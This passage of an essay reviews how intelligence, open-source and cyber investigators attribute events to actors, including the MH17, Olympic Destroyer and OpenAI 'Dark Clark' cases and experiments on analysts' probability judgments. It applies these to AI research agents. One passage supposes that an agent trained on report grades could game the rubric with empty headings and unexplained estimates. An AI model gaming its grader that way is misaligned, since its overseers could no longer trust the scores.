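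A strict reviewer could still object to the sentence. Standard 6 requires unambiguous language, and it is unclear whether "likely" applies to the operator, the motive or both. Standard 4 would require alternatives for each. But the reviewer would have to notice that the sentence makes two claims, and the directive does not tell reviewers to check for this. The directive also describes likelihood as that of "an event or development", which suits forecasts better than questions of blame. The UK wording covers the likelihood "that a statement is true", which suits accusations better, but it does not separate actors from motives either.

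Anyone who adapts these rules for an AI investigator therefore needs to add a rule that the event, the actor and the intent each get their own sentence, likelihood and evidence. The rule should also require the investigator to state whether its likelihood for the intent assumes that the named actor is responsible.

### Do the standards make analysis better?

Cardillo, who admired the directive, largely agreed with critics who said it only wrote down what good analysts already did. It "codified good analytic tradecraft" that agencies had often discussed but seldom documented. Cardillo saw a benefit in requiring analysts to show their work, because managers could then hold them to that requirement. Cardillo also denied that the emphasis on evidence discouraged analysts from taking a position, and reported that the Defense Intelligence Agency's scores had risen on most of the standards. The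 scores measure how closely reports followed the standards, so the rise doesn't establish that the agency's judgments became more accurate.

*Government-Private Sector Analytic Tradecraft Standards Conference* (2020) reports that experts at the meeting described the directive as listing the qualities that analysis should have, not how to produce it. An analyst can therefore describe every source and alternative properly and still weigh them badly. Bishop cites critics who find the standards elementary and regard grading reports after publication as a relic of production-line thinking. Bishop defends the standards as necessary but insufficient, and says they improve the worst work more than the best. *Why Tradecraft Will Not Save Intelligence Analysis*, published by War on the Rocks, argues that the attention to method distracts from the people who use intelligence to make decisions.

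Other critics doubt that analysts use the rules as intended. One opinion piece at The Cipher Brief warns that the standards could become a "performative" exercise. In another, *Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick*, a former analyst recalls writing and editing thousands of assessments, only a tiny percentage of which used the seven-band framework, and proposes four broader bands. Four bands would be easier to remember but would discard more information. An AI agent can avoid this tradeoff by printing the numerical probability next to the word.

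There is some evidence that assessments that follow the standards more closely are more often right. In *The Effect of Analytical Rigor on Accuracy of Intelligence Forecasts*, Manger and van der Weide (2025) used a US rating scale to score 105 assessments written by trainee analysts in the Dutch armed forces between 2018 and 2023. More rigorous assessments tended to predict events successfully, but rigour correlated only weakly with how precise the stated probabilities were. The result does not show that rigour caused the successes, because abler trainees may have been both more rigorous and better at forecasting. Unlike these forecasts, judgments about culprits and motives are often never proved right or wrong.

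The trainees' many 50–50 answers scored significantly lower for rigour than their successful predictions. Manger and van der Weide consider such answers uninformative. This gives an AI investigator reason to check whether "roughly even chance" follows from the evidence or is a way to avoid a difficult call.

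## How open-source and cyber investigators name those responsible

Intelligence standards govern the wording of an accusation, but an investigator who suspects company A still needs a way to link websites to the people responsible for them. Human rights investigators, journalists and security companies have developed methods for this, which work best for establishing what happened. The hardest disputes usually begin when investigators try to identify who was responsible.

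### From a video to a suspect

An open-source investigator with a video of an attack starts by preserving it, since whoever posted it may delete it. OHCHR notes that lawyers who want to use such material in a trial must typically establish its authenticity and its chain of custody, the record of who has held the file since its capture. The investigator then tries to find where the video was filmed by comparing buildings, road markings and the outline of the hills with satellite images. The time of upload gives the latest possible date, shadows help to establish the time of day, and a half-built house may narrow the date further. The investigator then checks the result against other footage, witness accounts and satellite images. Bellingcat has published guides to these techniques, and often shows the matching images side by side so that readers can repeat the comparison.

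To link an event to a military unit, investigators look for a number painted on a vehicle, a badge or distinctive damage. To link it to a person, they may need soldiers' own posts, telephone records or leaked databases. Bellingcat, for instance, traced the administrator of the deepfake site by cross-referencing data from password breaches, as *Turning OSINV inside the machine* recounts. Others can repeat that work only by handling the same breached data.

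Prosecutors of international crimes divide their evidence in a similar way. Crime-base evidence shows that a crime happened, where, and to whom. Linkage evidence connects the crime to a suspect, who may have been hundreds of kilometres away, and includes orders, chains of command, payments and reports the suspect received. Open sources tend to contain more crime-base evidence, because bystanders film attacks but seldom the meetings where someone orders them.

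Sometimes one video provides evidence of both a crime and who was responsible. In 2017 the International Criminal Court issued an arrest warrant for Mahmoud al-Werfalli, a Libyan commander, relying partly on videos that appeared to show him shooting prisoners or ordering others to shoot them. The link to a suspect can fail even when the crimes are well documented, as it did in the case of Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese militia leader. The court convicted Bemba in 2016 over murders, rapes and pillage by his troops in the Central African Republic. In 2018 its appeals judges overturned the conviction by three votes to two, mainly because the trial judges had made errors in deciding that Bemba failed to take reasonable measures against the crimes.

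### Flight MH17

On 17 July 2014 Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 broke up over a part of eastern Ukraine where Russian-backed separatists were fighting the government. All 298 people on board died. Investigators took almost five years to trace the missile to its launcher, a military unit and named suspects, and Russia contested their findings during that time.

The Dutch Safety Board, which investigates accidents and does not assign blame, concluded in October 2015 that the warhead of a Buk surface-to-air missile had exploded just outside the cockpit of Malaysia Airlines flight MH17. It relied on the damage to the wreckage, the sound on the cockpit voice recorder, and metal fragments, some with a distinctive bow-tie shape. Russia's defence ministry had earlier suggested that a Ukrainian fighter jet was close to the airliner. The Buk's Russian manufacturer accepted that a Buk had brought down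 the airliner, but argued that it was an older model, fired from near a village where Russia said Ukraine had Buk units.

Finding the launcher depended much more on open sources. Residents had posted pictures of a Buk launcher moving through separatist territory on the day of the crash. A video showed a launcher that appeared to be missing a missile. Russia's defence ministry said a billboard in the video showed it was filmed in a town under Ukrainian control, but open-source investigators matched the scene to Luhansk, which the separatists held. In September 2016 the Joint Investigation Team, made up of police and prosecutors from five countries including Ukraine, concluded that the missile came from a field near Pervomaiskyi in separatist territory. It also concluded that the launcher had come from Russia and gone back there.

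Bellingcat identified the unit by comparing the launcher with one in videos of a Russian military convoy from June 2014. Dents, damage to the side skirt and the remains of a painted number all matched. The convoy belonged to Russia's 53rd Anti-Aircraft Missile Brigade, based in Kursk. The Joint Investigation Team made its own comparison with many other Buk launchers and announced the same conclusion in May 2018. Russia replied that the videos were doctored, and produced papers that it said showed the missile had gone to a unit in Soviet Ukraine in 1986. Even if genuine, the papers would not show who had the missile in 2014, and they contained nothing about the launcher.

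Either a Russian or a separatist crew could still have operated the brigade's launcher, and the Joint Investigation Team never established who fired it. In 2019 Dutch prosecutors charged four men, whom they accused of helping to obtain and deploy the launcher. The case relied heavily on intercepted telephone calls and phone-mast data, which open-source investigators could not have collected themselves. In November 2022 a Dutch court convicted three of the men in their absence. It acquitted the fourth, Oleg Pulatov, for lack of evidence that he had contributed to the launcher's use. In February 2023 the Joint Investigation Team reported "strong indications" that President Putin had approved the supply of the weapon, but it lacked the evidence to prosecute anyone else.

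The courts also considered what the crew meant to hit. The Dutch court held that mistaking the airliner for a military aircraft would not excuse the defendants, because they had no legal right to shoot down either. In July 2025 the European Court of Human Rights found that the crew had fired at the aircraft intentionally, most likely believing it to be military. It held Russia responsible without needing to decide exactly who had fired, because it found that Russia was responsible for the actions of both its own soldiers and the separatists.

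A research agent that writes "Russia shot down MH17" would be close to the 2025 judgment but would leave out most of the uncertainty. It would be better to write that a launcher from a Russian brigade fired the missile, that an international court has held Russia responsible, and that nobody has publicly established who was in the launcher.

### How sure an inquiry must be before it names someone

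UN inquiries usually use the standard of "reasonable grounds to believe". OHCHR's guidance explains this roughly as enough reliable and consistent information for a reasonably prudent person to believe that something happened. This standard is lower than the criminal one, proof beyond reasonable doubt, and suits bodies that cannot compel witnesses or impose punishment. The International Criminal Court uses the same words for issuing an arrest warrant, but requires "substantial grounds" to send a case to trial and proof beyond reasonable doubt to convict. Because the standard rises at each stage, an acquittal does not by itself show that the warrant was unjustified.

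Because the standard is low, inquiries have been careful about publishing names. The UN commission on Darfur compiled a list of 51 suspects in 2005 and handed it over in a sealed envelope, citing due process and witness safety among its reasons. The UN mission on Myanmar, however, publicly named six senior military officers in 2018. When Bellingcat reported on the 53rd Brigade in February 2016, it gave investigators an uncensored version, then published one that obscured the identities of many soldiers.

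An AI agent could follow the same practice and pass a suspect's name and the evidence to an editor. It should also state which standard it applied. "Reasonable grounds to believe" has no agreed percentage, so an agent should not convert a UN finding into a probability such as 60%.

### How cyber investigators work

In their influential 2015 article *Attributing Cyber Attacks*, Thomas Rid and Ben Buchanan divide attribution into three levels. At the tactical, or technical, level, investigators examine the malicious code, servers and logs to learn how the attack worked. At the operational level, they ask how much planning the attack took, what the attackers already knew about the victim, and what resources and skills they needed. At the strategic level, they ask who was responsible and why, and how much the attack matters.

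For the forty websites, the code and hosting records would be technical evidence. An operational analyst might notice that someone had prepared forty different designs weeks in advance, which would make a spontaneous prank unlikely. Whether company A gave the order is a strategic question. Rid and Buchanan treat attribution as a matter of degree. Each level contributes to it, and they warn against expecting one technical clue to settle it. But their strategic level combines the questions of who acted and why, so an agent using the scheme still has to separate the two.

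Security companies often track an operation for months before they name a sponsor. They group intrusions that share servers, code or habits into a cluster and give it a neutral label. In December 2020, the security firm now called Mandiant gave the label UNC2452 ("UNC" stands for "uncategorised") to hackers who had broken into US government networks through SolarWinds software. The US government blamed Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR, in April 2021. Mandiant waited until April 2022 to merge the cluster with APT29, its name for a group it already linked to the SVR.

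A neutral label lets investigators link several events to one operator without saying who the operator is. An agent could do the same by writing "the operator of the forty websites" until it has better evidence. Some labels that look neutral include an attribution. Microsoft gives Russian state groups names ending in "Blizzard" and Iranian ones names ending in "Sandstorm", so an agent that repeats such a name also repeats Microsoft's attribution. Merging clusters is also risky, because a mistaken link can attribute one group's whole history to another.

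Influence operations need the same caution. In the Doppelgänger campaign, pro-Kremlin operators cloned the websites of real newspapers. The German newsroom CORRECTIV and the forensics organisation Qurium traced the chain of redirections that took a reader's browser to a cloned site. According to *Turning OSINV inside the machine*, the chain led through a Ukrainian service provider to traces pointing towards Russia's defence ministry, and the US Justice Department later corroborated the findings and seized some thirty domains. In its own announcement, the department said that Russia's presidential administration directed the campaign. These conclusions point to different offices of the same state, but both may be right, since the owner of a network connection need not be the person giving the orders.

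### Olympic Destroyer

The best-known false flag in cyber attribution began during the opening ceremony of the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea, on 9 February 2018. Malicious software, soon called Olympic Destroyer, knocked out the organisers' website, Wi-Fi and other systems. Researchers found fragments in it that resembled the tools of North Korean, Chinese and Russian hackers, and different companies emphasised different fragments.

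The strongest clue to who made Olympic Destroyer seemed to be a "Rich header", a hidden record of the tools used to build a program. The header in one part of Olympic Destroyer exactly matched the one in a program from Lazarus, a North Korean group. In March 2018 the security company Kaspersky showed that the header was forged. It listed an older version of Microsoft's programming tools than the rest of the code required, so someone had apparently copied it from the Lazarus program.

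Proving the forgery did not reveal who was responsible for it. Another researcher, Michael Matonis, found a better lead by tracing the infrastructure behind booby-trapped documents to a web domain that the FBI had connected with the 2016 hacking of US state election systems. In October 2020 US prosecutors charged six officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, with this and other attacks. The prosecutors described the Olympic attack as retaliation for the ban on Russian athletes competing under their own flag. That motive is plausible, but it rests on different evidence from the link to the GRU. North Korea's presumed motive for disrupting a South Korean event had also seemed plausible in February 2018.

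### What OpenAI's October 2026 report establishes

On 8 October 2026, OpenAI published *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, a report on two groups of accounts it had banned. The report calls the Russian group "Dark Clark", after "Mia Clark", the fake head of the Social Research Center, a research organisation in Latin America. It calls the Iranian group "Bogus Bylines", because the operators used seven invented journalists to place articles about the war between the United States and Iran. The table sorts the report's main statements by level.

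| Level | Statement | Main evidence | Can outsiders check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event | False stories, fake recordings and bylined articles circulated | Public pages, fact-checks, official denials | Largely |
| Event | The banned accounts helped to make some of this material | Records of ChatGPT use | No |
| Actor | The operators were in Russia and Iran | Account data, including the language of prompts | No |
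| Actor | The Russian group controlled the research centre | Internal memos on wages and hiring | In part, by asking the centre's staff |
| Actor | The Russian group may have links to an organisation called Politology | Questions to ChatGPT; overlapping claims of credit | In part |
| Intent | The Russian group wanted to damage Ukraine's reputation and influence local politics | Published material and internal memos | In part |

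Reporters have checked some of the events. In *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), NPR found posts by one invented journalist in the community section of Daily Kos, an American news site, and cited NBC News's count of at least 21 articles by four other invented journalists at Middle East Monitor. Middle East Monitor has since removed the author pages, so later investigators may need archived copies. Johnson (2026) reports in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* that a fake recording of a water company employee in Bolivia prompted an official denial.

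Connecting these events to the banned accounts is harder. In internal memos, the Russian operators said they had posed as education officials in Lima and tricked schools into holding events that featured Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whose movement killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian outlet reported such an event, and a Polish article about it drew a response from a member of the European Parliament. But NPR adds that the operators took credit in other cases for events they had not caused. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) quotes OpenAI's warning that the operators' claims of impact "cannot be taken at face value". A school that still had the fake email could settle whether it led to the event. Without such evidence, an outsider can verify that the event happened but has to trust OpenAI and the operators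 about its cause.

The evidence for where the operators were is also mostly private. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that the Russian group wrote to ChatGPT mainly in Russian and the Iranian group in Persian, and that both connected through VPNs, which hide a user's location. Language alone is weak evidence, since many Russian speakers live outside Russia. OpenAI's earlier reports use similar clues. *Operation “VAGue Focus”* (2025) notes that accounts wrote in Chinese and were mostly active during mainland Chinese business hours, but Singapore keeps the same time and has many Chinese speakers. *“Data Center Bandwagon” Campaign* (2026) says that accounts "likely originated in China", which at least makes clear that the location is a judgment. OpenAI may have stronger account data in all these cases, but readers cannot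 assess it.

OpenAI did not name a Russian agency. It inferred that the operators controlled the Social Research Center because their memos discussed wage scales, hiring and firing. The memos are good evidence of control if they are accurate. The evidence for a possible link to Politology, a successor to the influence network of the late mercenary leader Yevgeny Prigozhin, is weaker. Johnson reports that the operators asked ChatGPT about Politology far more than about any other Russian organisation. Lautman (2026) reports in *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network* that they also claimed credit for activities others had linked to Politology, such as a false story about Argentina's president buying Cartier collars for dogs. These operators are known to have claimed credit for other people's work, so the overlap may show only that they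 did so again. OpenAI could not determine whether one organisation was behind both operations.

To conclude that the SVR ran Dark Clark, an agent would have to show that Politology ran it and that the SVR controlled Politology at the time. Lautman describes leaked documents, published by the journalism network Forbidden Stories in February 2026, which indicate that the SVR had taken over Politology. They support the second claim but not the first. In July, the research group INPACT found invoices showing that Politology paid for ChatGPT and Claude, but it did not connect those subscriptions to Dark Clark.

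Some retellings have already skipped this step. The summary of Dubrovsky's *The Kremlin's “Dark Clark”*, a Russian-language article at Radio Svoboda, states that Russia's special services created the fictional Clark. BlackSeaNews' *OpenAI Uncovered a Russian AI Campaign Aimed at Schools* (2026), in Ukrainian, says the researchers found that Politology ran the campaign. An agent searching in several languages could mistake these stronger wordings of the same report for new evidence.

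The public material gives fair support to the claim of intent to harm Ukraine, because a series of false stories in several countries all damaged its reputation. The purpose of the research centre is less clear. It said it studied relations between India and Latin America, and much of its published work was original research by local employees who apparently knew nothing of any Russian connection. Johnson describes the centre as a means of seeding propaganda, while Lautman writes that its researchers produced legitimate work. The employees' intentions differed from those of whoever hired them, so saying "the centre wanted to harm Ukraine" would be unfair to most of its staff.

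Antoniuk reports that OpenAI did not identify the people or organisations responsible for the Iranian operation, and NPR quotes the company's judgment that the activity was consistent with "a commercial actor running a for-hire influence campaign". If that is right, the operators may have wanted money while their client wanted political influence. The articles show which views someone wanted to promote, but not who paid for them. An agent should therefore not report "accounts originating in Iran" as "the Iranian government".

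Calling something a covert influence operation already makes a claim about intent. OpenAI's August 2026 report, *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia*, defines such operations as deceptive attempts to manipulate opinion or politics that hide the actors' identity or intentions. The report concerned the International Burke Institute, a supposed expert community in Israel. Brandt provides an outside check in *The influence operation that ran on borrowed reputations*, which found that the institute's site listed at least three current or former experts of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, none of whom had heard of the institute. This confirms that the institute misled its readers, but it is not evidence that Russians ran it.

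### Naming actors on evidence that others cannot see

Companies and governments have good reasons to withhold evidence. Account records contain private data, and a detailed explanation of how investigators recognised an operator would help the next one avoid detection. Waiting for public proof can also harm people. The staff of the Social Research Center might have gone on working for a hidden employer, and editors might have kept accepting articles from people who did not exist. An attribution made without public evidence can also turn out to be right. The *Washington Post* reported in February 2018 that US intelligence officials blamed the GRU for Olympic Destroyer, more than two years before prosecutors published detailed charges.

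But outsiders cannot tell such a case from a mistake when the accusation appears. In November 2022 the Associated Press, citing an anonymous US intelligence official, reported that Russian missiles had crossed into Poland and killed two people. The explosion and deaths were real, but Poland and NATO said the next day that the missile was probably a Ukrainian one fired in defence against a Russian attack, and the agency withdrew its story. The error could have been disastrous if governments had acted on the first account. The accuser may also have something to gain, since a government may want to embarrass an enemy and a company may want to show that it polices its products.

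Secrecy can also make people doubt a correct accusation. When the FBI blamed North Korea for the 2014 hack of Sony Pictures, it said it could not publish all its evidence, and some security experts publicly doubted the conclusion. Rid and Buchanan argue that publishing more detail makes an attribution more credible and improves its quality, because outsiders can find errors and add their own evidence.

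Publishing an account of the operation early seems well justified, since potential victims can use it even if the sponsor is unknown. Naming the sponsor on private evidence is harder to justify, especially when the accused is a private person or small company that has no good way to answer. OpenAI's decision to describe Dark Clark in detail without naming an agency fits this distinction well. When naming the sponsor is urgent, an accuser could let independent reviewers examine the evidence in confidence and publish their verdict, including any disagreement.

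A research agent usually sees only the published accusation. It can write "OpenAI reports, from account data it has not published, that the operators were in Russia" as a verified finding about what OpenAI reported. The operators' location remains OpenAI's judgment, even if ten news articles repeat it.

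## Experiments on human analysts and their readers

Most rules that human analysts follow come from experience and past failures, which does not guarantee that they work. Researchers have tested some of them on students, officials and working analysts, with mixed results. Anyone training an AI investigator to follow these rules should know which ones worked in these tests.

### Whether raters agree on a good report

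ODNI grades finished intelligence reports on a rating scale built from Directive 203. A developer who trains an agent on such grades needs different raters to give the same report similar scores, or the agent will learn from noise. Researchers usually measure this agreement with the intra-class correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the reports rather than from differences between raters or chance. A value of 1 means all raters give each report the same score. By a common convention, values below 0.40 are poor and those above 0.75 are excellent.

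In *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman* (2018), Marcoci, Vercammen and Burgman reported what they believed was the first test of the scale. They gave it to 41 untrained postgraduate students in London, and the average score of three students had a correlation of only 0.29. Another 36 students first spent 45 minutes grading a practice report in small groups, and for them the correlation was 0.61. The second figure comes from ten reports, so the improvement could be due to chance.

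The same three researchers and seven colleagues ran a larger experiment, published in 2019. They recruited 15 people in Melbourne who had or were studying for research degrees in the humanities and had marked essays before. The raters trained for two hours, grading sample reports and discussing disagreements until they reached consensus. Each rater then graded the same 64 reports over four days. Test users of an online reasoning platform had written the reports about four invented intelligence problems, which came with all the information needed to solve them. The raters applied eight of the nine standards, leaving out the one on explaining changes from earlier judgments.

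The correlation for a single rater was 0.37, so almost two thirds of the variation in one person's scores did not reflect the quality of the reports. It rose to 0.61 for averages of three raters and 0.90 for the average of all fifteen. Averaging helps because the raters' individual quirks partly cancel out. If one rater's correlation is *r*, the average of *k* raters should reach *kr*/[1 + (*k* − 1)*r*]. This formula gives 0.63 for three raters and 0.90 for fifteen, close to the actual results. It assumes the raters make unrelated errors, which would be a poor assumption for three runs of one AI model.

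Much of the disagreement came from one standard, which asked raters to judge whether a report used charts and other visual material well. Without that standard, three raters reached 0.76, about as good as six raters with it.

These raters were academics judging invented problems. Experienced intelligence staff might agree more often, but real reports are harder to judge. Van Gelder, a member of the same research project, explains that under ODNI's procedure two raters agree on a grade and a third checks it. Nobody outside the agencies knows how reliable that procedure is on real reports.

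High agreement would not make the grades right, either. In the 2018 study, the trained students' scores correlated at 0.61 with those of the platform's developers, who knew the problems well, so the scale seems to capture something about reasoning. But the Melbourne raters complained of box-ticking, and one felt that the scale "rewarded just putting headings and separating information". An agent trained on such grades could learn to write separate headings for the event, the actor and the intent, and put the same unsupported accusation under all three. Another rater noticed that a report could lose more for explaining a probability badly than for not explaining it, which would teach an agent to leave its estimates unexplained.

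### How accurate analysts' probabilities are

Some of the best evidence on working analysts comes from Canada. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, checked 1,514 forecasts that 15 government analysts made about the Middle East and Africa between 2005 and 2011. The analysts gave each forecast a numerical probability in internal versions of their reports. One forecast was a 1 in 10 chance that either of two countries would decide to start a war within six months.

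The forecasts were very good. About 94% fell on the correct side of even odds, and the mean Brier score was 0.074, compared with 0.25 for someone who always answered 50%. The analysts' main error was underconfidence. Events they considered likely happened more often than they had estimated, and events they considered unlikely happened less often. The typical gap was about 13 percentage points, and it was wider on questions that were harder or mattered more to policymakers, perhaps because analysts are especially cautious when a mistake would be serious.

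Mandel and Barnes found that a simple correction (for example, changing 75% to 90% and 25% to 10%) would have cut the gap to about 5 points. They fitted and tested the correction on the same forecasts, so it would probably do less well on new ones.

The study leaves out many forecasts that were too vague to score. About 16% had no number because the analyst used a word such as "could", and a fifth of the others had no clear outcome. When Mandel and Barnes added either group back under rough assumptions, the Brier score rose to no more than 0.10. Their follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, examined 2,013 forecasts expressed in words and again found good calibration with some underconfidence. It also found no sign that the analysts did well mainly because their topics were easy.

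Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, found the opposite bias, overconfidence, in a much larger group. At four defence colleges, 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners estimated the chances that statements were true, such as the claim that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. Statements they gave a 90% chance were true 57% of the time, and when they were completely certain, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. Their average Brier score was 0.280, and about two thirds of them would have done better by answering 50% to every question.

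The officials also tended to believe whatever statement they were asked about. Friedman wrote 280 questions in two opposite versions. Some officials estimated the chance that ISIS had killed more civilians than Boko Haram since 2010, while others estimated the chance that Boko Haram had killed more. The averages for the two versions should total at most 100%, but they totaled 110%.

This bias matters a lot for accusations. Friedman cites the aluminium tubes that Iraq was importing in 2002. US analysts concentrated on whether the tubes were for enriching uranium, when they were for conventional rockets. Similarly, it is risky to ask an investigator, "What are the chances that company A ran the websites?" It would be safer to ask for probabilities that add up to 100% across company A, each known rival and an unknown operator.

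Brief training made officials' probability estimates more accurate. Friedman had a randomly chosen group spend about two minutes reading about the overconfidence of earlier participants. Their average Brier score was 0.274, compared with 0.291 for the officials who did not do the reading, almost entirely because they gave less extreme answers. But 0.274 is still worse than the score for answering 50% every time, and nobody tested whether the effect lasted.

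The Canadian analysts chose which forecasts to make about regions they knew, and colleagues and managers questioned their drafts. Friedman's officials gave quick answers to somebody else's questions. It's hard to say which group an AI agent would resemble, and a correction that helps one group can harm the other. The Canadian correction turns 90% into 100%, which would have made Friedman's officials certain of statements that were true 57% of the time. Developers therefore need to measure an agent's own errors before they adjust its probabilities.

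### What readers understand by "likely"

Even a well-calibrated estimate can mislead if readers misunderstand the words that express it. *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, by Budescu, Broomell and Por, studied this problem in climate reports, which use a scale of probability words much like that of the intelligence agencies. *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, a later study by Budescu, Por and colleagues, covered 24 countries and 17 languages. The climate reports use "very likely" to mean a probability above 90%, but according to Fordham University, where Budescu works, most participants took it to mean around 70%. Printing the numbers beside the words helped, and doubled the share of correct readings for the most extreme terms.

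Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, ran a similar experiment with the terms from Directive 203. They showed 924 members of the public eight sentences from US intelligence reports and asked for lowest, best and highest estimates of the probability the writers meant. One group saw the words alone, and another saw the official range in brackets after each term, as in "very unlikely (05–20%)". Two more groups could look up the range, one by clicking a link to a table and the other by moving the mouse over the term.

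When readers saw only words, their ranges overlapped with the official ones by an average of 32%, compared with 66% when they saw the numbers in brackets. The link and the mouse-over text helped much less. People rarely look up definitions. Wintle and colleagues report that in one of the climate experiments, readers opened the linked table only one time in eight.

These percentages understate how well readers agreed with the official ranges. "Likely" officially means 55–80%, but someone who took it to mean 60–75% would score only 60%. *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021) reanalysed the data so that a reader who stayed within the official range would score 100%. Agreement rose to 51% for words alone, about 60% for the two groups that could look up the range, and 82% for numbers in brackets. Both measures therefore support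 putting numbers in brackets. Readers did worst on "unlikely", which is a problem for an agent that needs this word to describe a 38% chance that company A is responsible.

This experiment asked readers what the writers meant by a word while the answer was printed next to it. The results show that readers notice the numbers and accept them, but not that the numbers would help an editor make better decisions about whether to publish a name.

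In *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2015) instead derived the ranges from how people already use the words. This should reduce misunderstandings but can't remove them, because the same person may read a word differently in different contexts. *Communicating the uncertainty in estimated greenhouse gas emissions from agriculture* cites earlier work in which readers took the same term to mean a higher probability when the outcome was severe. If this also holds for accusations, "company A may have rigged the vote" will sound more probable than "company A may have rented the server", even if the writer considers them equally probable.

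Numbers also have a drawback. *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers* (Collins and Mandel, 2019) found that words convey an implied recommendation more clearly than they convey a probability, while numbers do the reverse. An editor who reads "38%" may wonder what to do next, so an agent should give the number and state its recommendation separately.

### Whether readers confuse confidence with likelihood

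Directive 203 tells analysts to keep confidence and likelihood in separate sentences, but this may not be enough. In *Probability and confidence*, Duke (2023) gave participants descriptions of three overseas military operations, with analysts' judgments about them, and asked for numerical estimates and a decision to approve or delay each operation. Numerical ranges, whether in the text or in a separate table, helped readers interpret likelihood but not confidence. Readers should have given wider ranges when the analyst had low confidence, but they did not adjust their ranges correctly. In a final experiment with 510 people, decisions to approve an operation matched the confidence level better when Duke explained where the analyst's uncertainty came from.

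In another experiment, readers made almost exactly the mistake that the directive is meant to prevent. Statements of confidence changed readers' estimates of an event's probability more than the width of the range around those estimates. "Low confidence" can therefore make an accusation sound less probable, when the writer meant only that the estimate could easily move in either direction.

Part of the trouble is that "confidence" has several meanings. *Analytic Confidence* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2018) distinguishes three: how reliable the available evidence is, how far reasonable people could disagree about the probability, and how much the estimate could change with new information. These can vary independently. An agent might have excellent hosting records for company A, yet expect the bank's payment records to change its estimate completely. An editor who read only "moderate confidence"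 would learn neither fact. A sentence such as "we have not seen the payment records, which could settle the question" is more useful, and is close to the kind of explanation that helped Duke's readers.

### Analysis of competing hypotheses

Intelligence agencies also teach methods meant to improve the judgment itself. One of the best known is analysis of competing hypotheses, which Richards Heuer developed at the CIA. The analyst draws a table with the possible explanations along the top and the evidence down the side, and marks whether each item is consistent with each explanation. Evidence that fits every explanation doesn't help the analyst choose between them. The analyst favours the explanation with the least evidence against it, rather than the one with the most evidence for it. The method is meant to counter confirmation bias, the tendency to look for support for a favourite theory.

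Mandeep Dhami, Ian Belton and David Mandel tested the method in *The "Analysis of Competing Hypotheses" in Intelligence Analysis* (2019). They randomly assigned 50 intelligence analysts to use it or not on a problem with known correct probabilities. They also studied the analysts' written notes. Analysts trained in the method did not follow all its steps. The evidence on whether it reduced confirmation bias was mixed, and it may have made judgments less consistent and less accurate.

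Mandel, Christopher Karvetski and Dhami had reported a related result in *Boosting Intelligence Analysts' Judgment Accuracy* (2018). The two papers apparently used the same group of analysts, so they should probably count as one test. Analysts who used the method were better at judging which information was useful, but their final probabilities were slightly less accurate than those of analysts who used no particular method. By contrast, adjusting each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100%, then averaging them across analysts, reduced the error by 61%.

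An older experiment dealt more directly with accusations. In 1989 an explosion in a gun turret on the battleship USS Iowa killed 47 sailors. The US Navy concluded that one of the dead had probably caused it on purpose, then withdrew that finding two years later and apologised to the sailor's family. Paul Lehner and colleagues, in *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* (2008), gave 24 people evidence about the case and asked them to weigh sabotage against accidental causes. The method reduced confirmation bias, but only among people with no experience as analysts. The experiment could not show whether the method led people to the right answer, because investigators never agreed on what caused the explosion.

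A weakness in the basic version of the method could explain some of these results. It can lead analysts to set aside evidence that fits two explanations, even when it fits one much better. An analyst would probably mark the shared hosting provider and the foreign-language comments as consistent with both company A and a rival, and set them aside, though in the earlier calculation those two clues raised the probability for company A from 10% to 38%.

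Asking people to estimate likelihood ratios would avoid this problem in theory. Karvetski, Mandel and Daniel Irwin tested this in *Improving Probability Judgment in Intelligence Analysis* (2020) with a procedure that took people through Bayes' rule step by step. Neither this procedure nor analysis of competing hypotheses made people's probabilities more accurate or helped them deal with correlated evidence.

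Other structured techniques have had little testing. Marcoci and colleagues cite a review of twelve techniques in an official US handbook. Researchers had studied only six, produced credible studies of three, and found consistent benefits from one.

### What to copy

These experiments give good reasons to have an AI investigator print a number next to each probability word and have several independent raters judge its reports. They also support asking the investigator to give probabilities for all the suspects at once and to say what is missing from the evidence instead of relying on a confidence label. There is little reason to expect that training an agent to fill in the table from analysis of competing hypotheses will make its conclusions more accurate, though the table may still be a convenient way to show an editor which explanations the agent considered.

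It is much less clear whether any of these practices would prevent an unfounded accusation, because hardly any of the experiments scored claims about actors or intentions separately. Friedman's questions were mostly about facts that anyone could look up. The raters in Melbourne graded whole reports, and could have given high marks to one that used a single "likely" for both the culprit and the motive. Mandel and Barnes came close to having the right data in the Canadian study, since about a quarter of the 3,881 judgments they collected were explanatory, such as judgments of what had probably caused a past event. They scored none of these because they were studying forecasts. Scoring the explanations would have required someone to investigate each past event again, whereas a forecast can be checked against what later happens.

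## Tests of whether AI research reports match their sources

If a research agent misreports the registration records of the forty websites, its conclusions about company A will be unreliable however carefully it reasons. Researchers have done much more testing of whether agents report such basic facts faithfully than of the accusations agents make. Most of these tests use general research tasks, health questions or everyday searches, so their error rates may not carry over to investigations.

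A cited statement can go wrong in four ways. The agent might cite a registry page that never existed, or a real one that has nothing to do with company A. It might write that company A ran the sites when the cited article only calls it a suspect. Or it might accurately repeat a newspaper's mistake. A reader can catch an invented page by opening the link, and an unsupported or exaggerated claim by reading the page, but checking the citation won't reveal the newspaper's mistake.

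### Links to pages that do not exist

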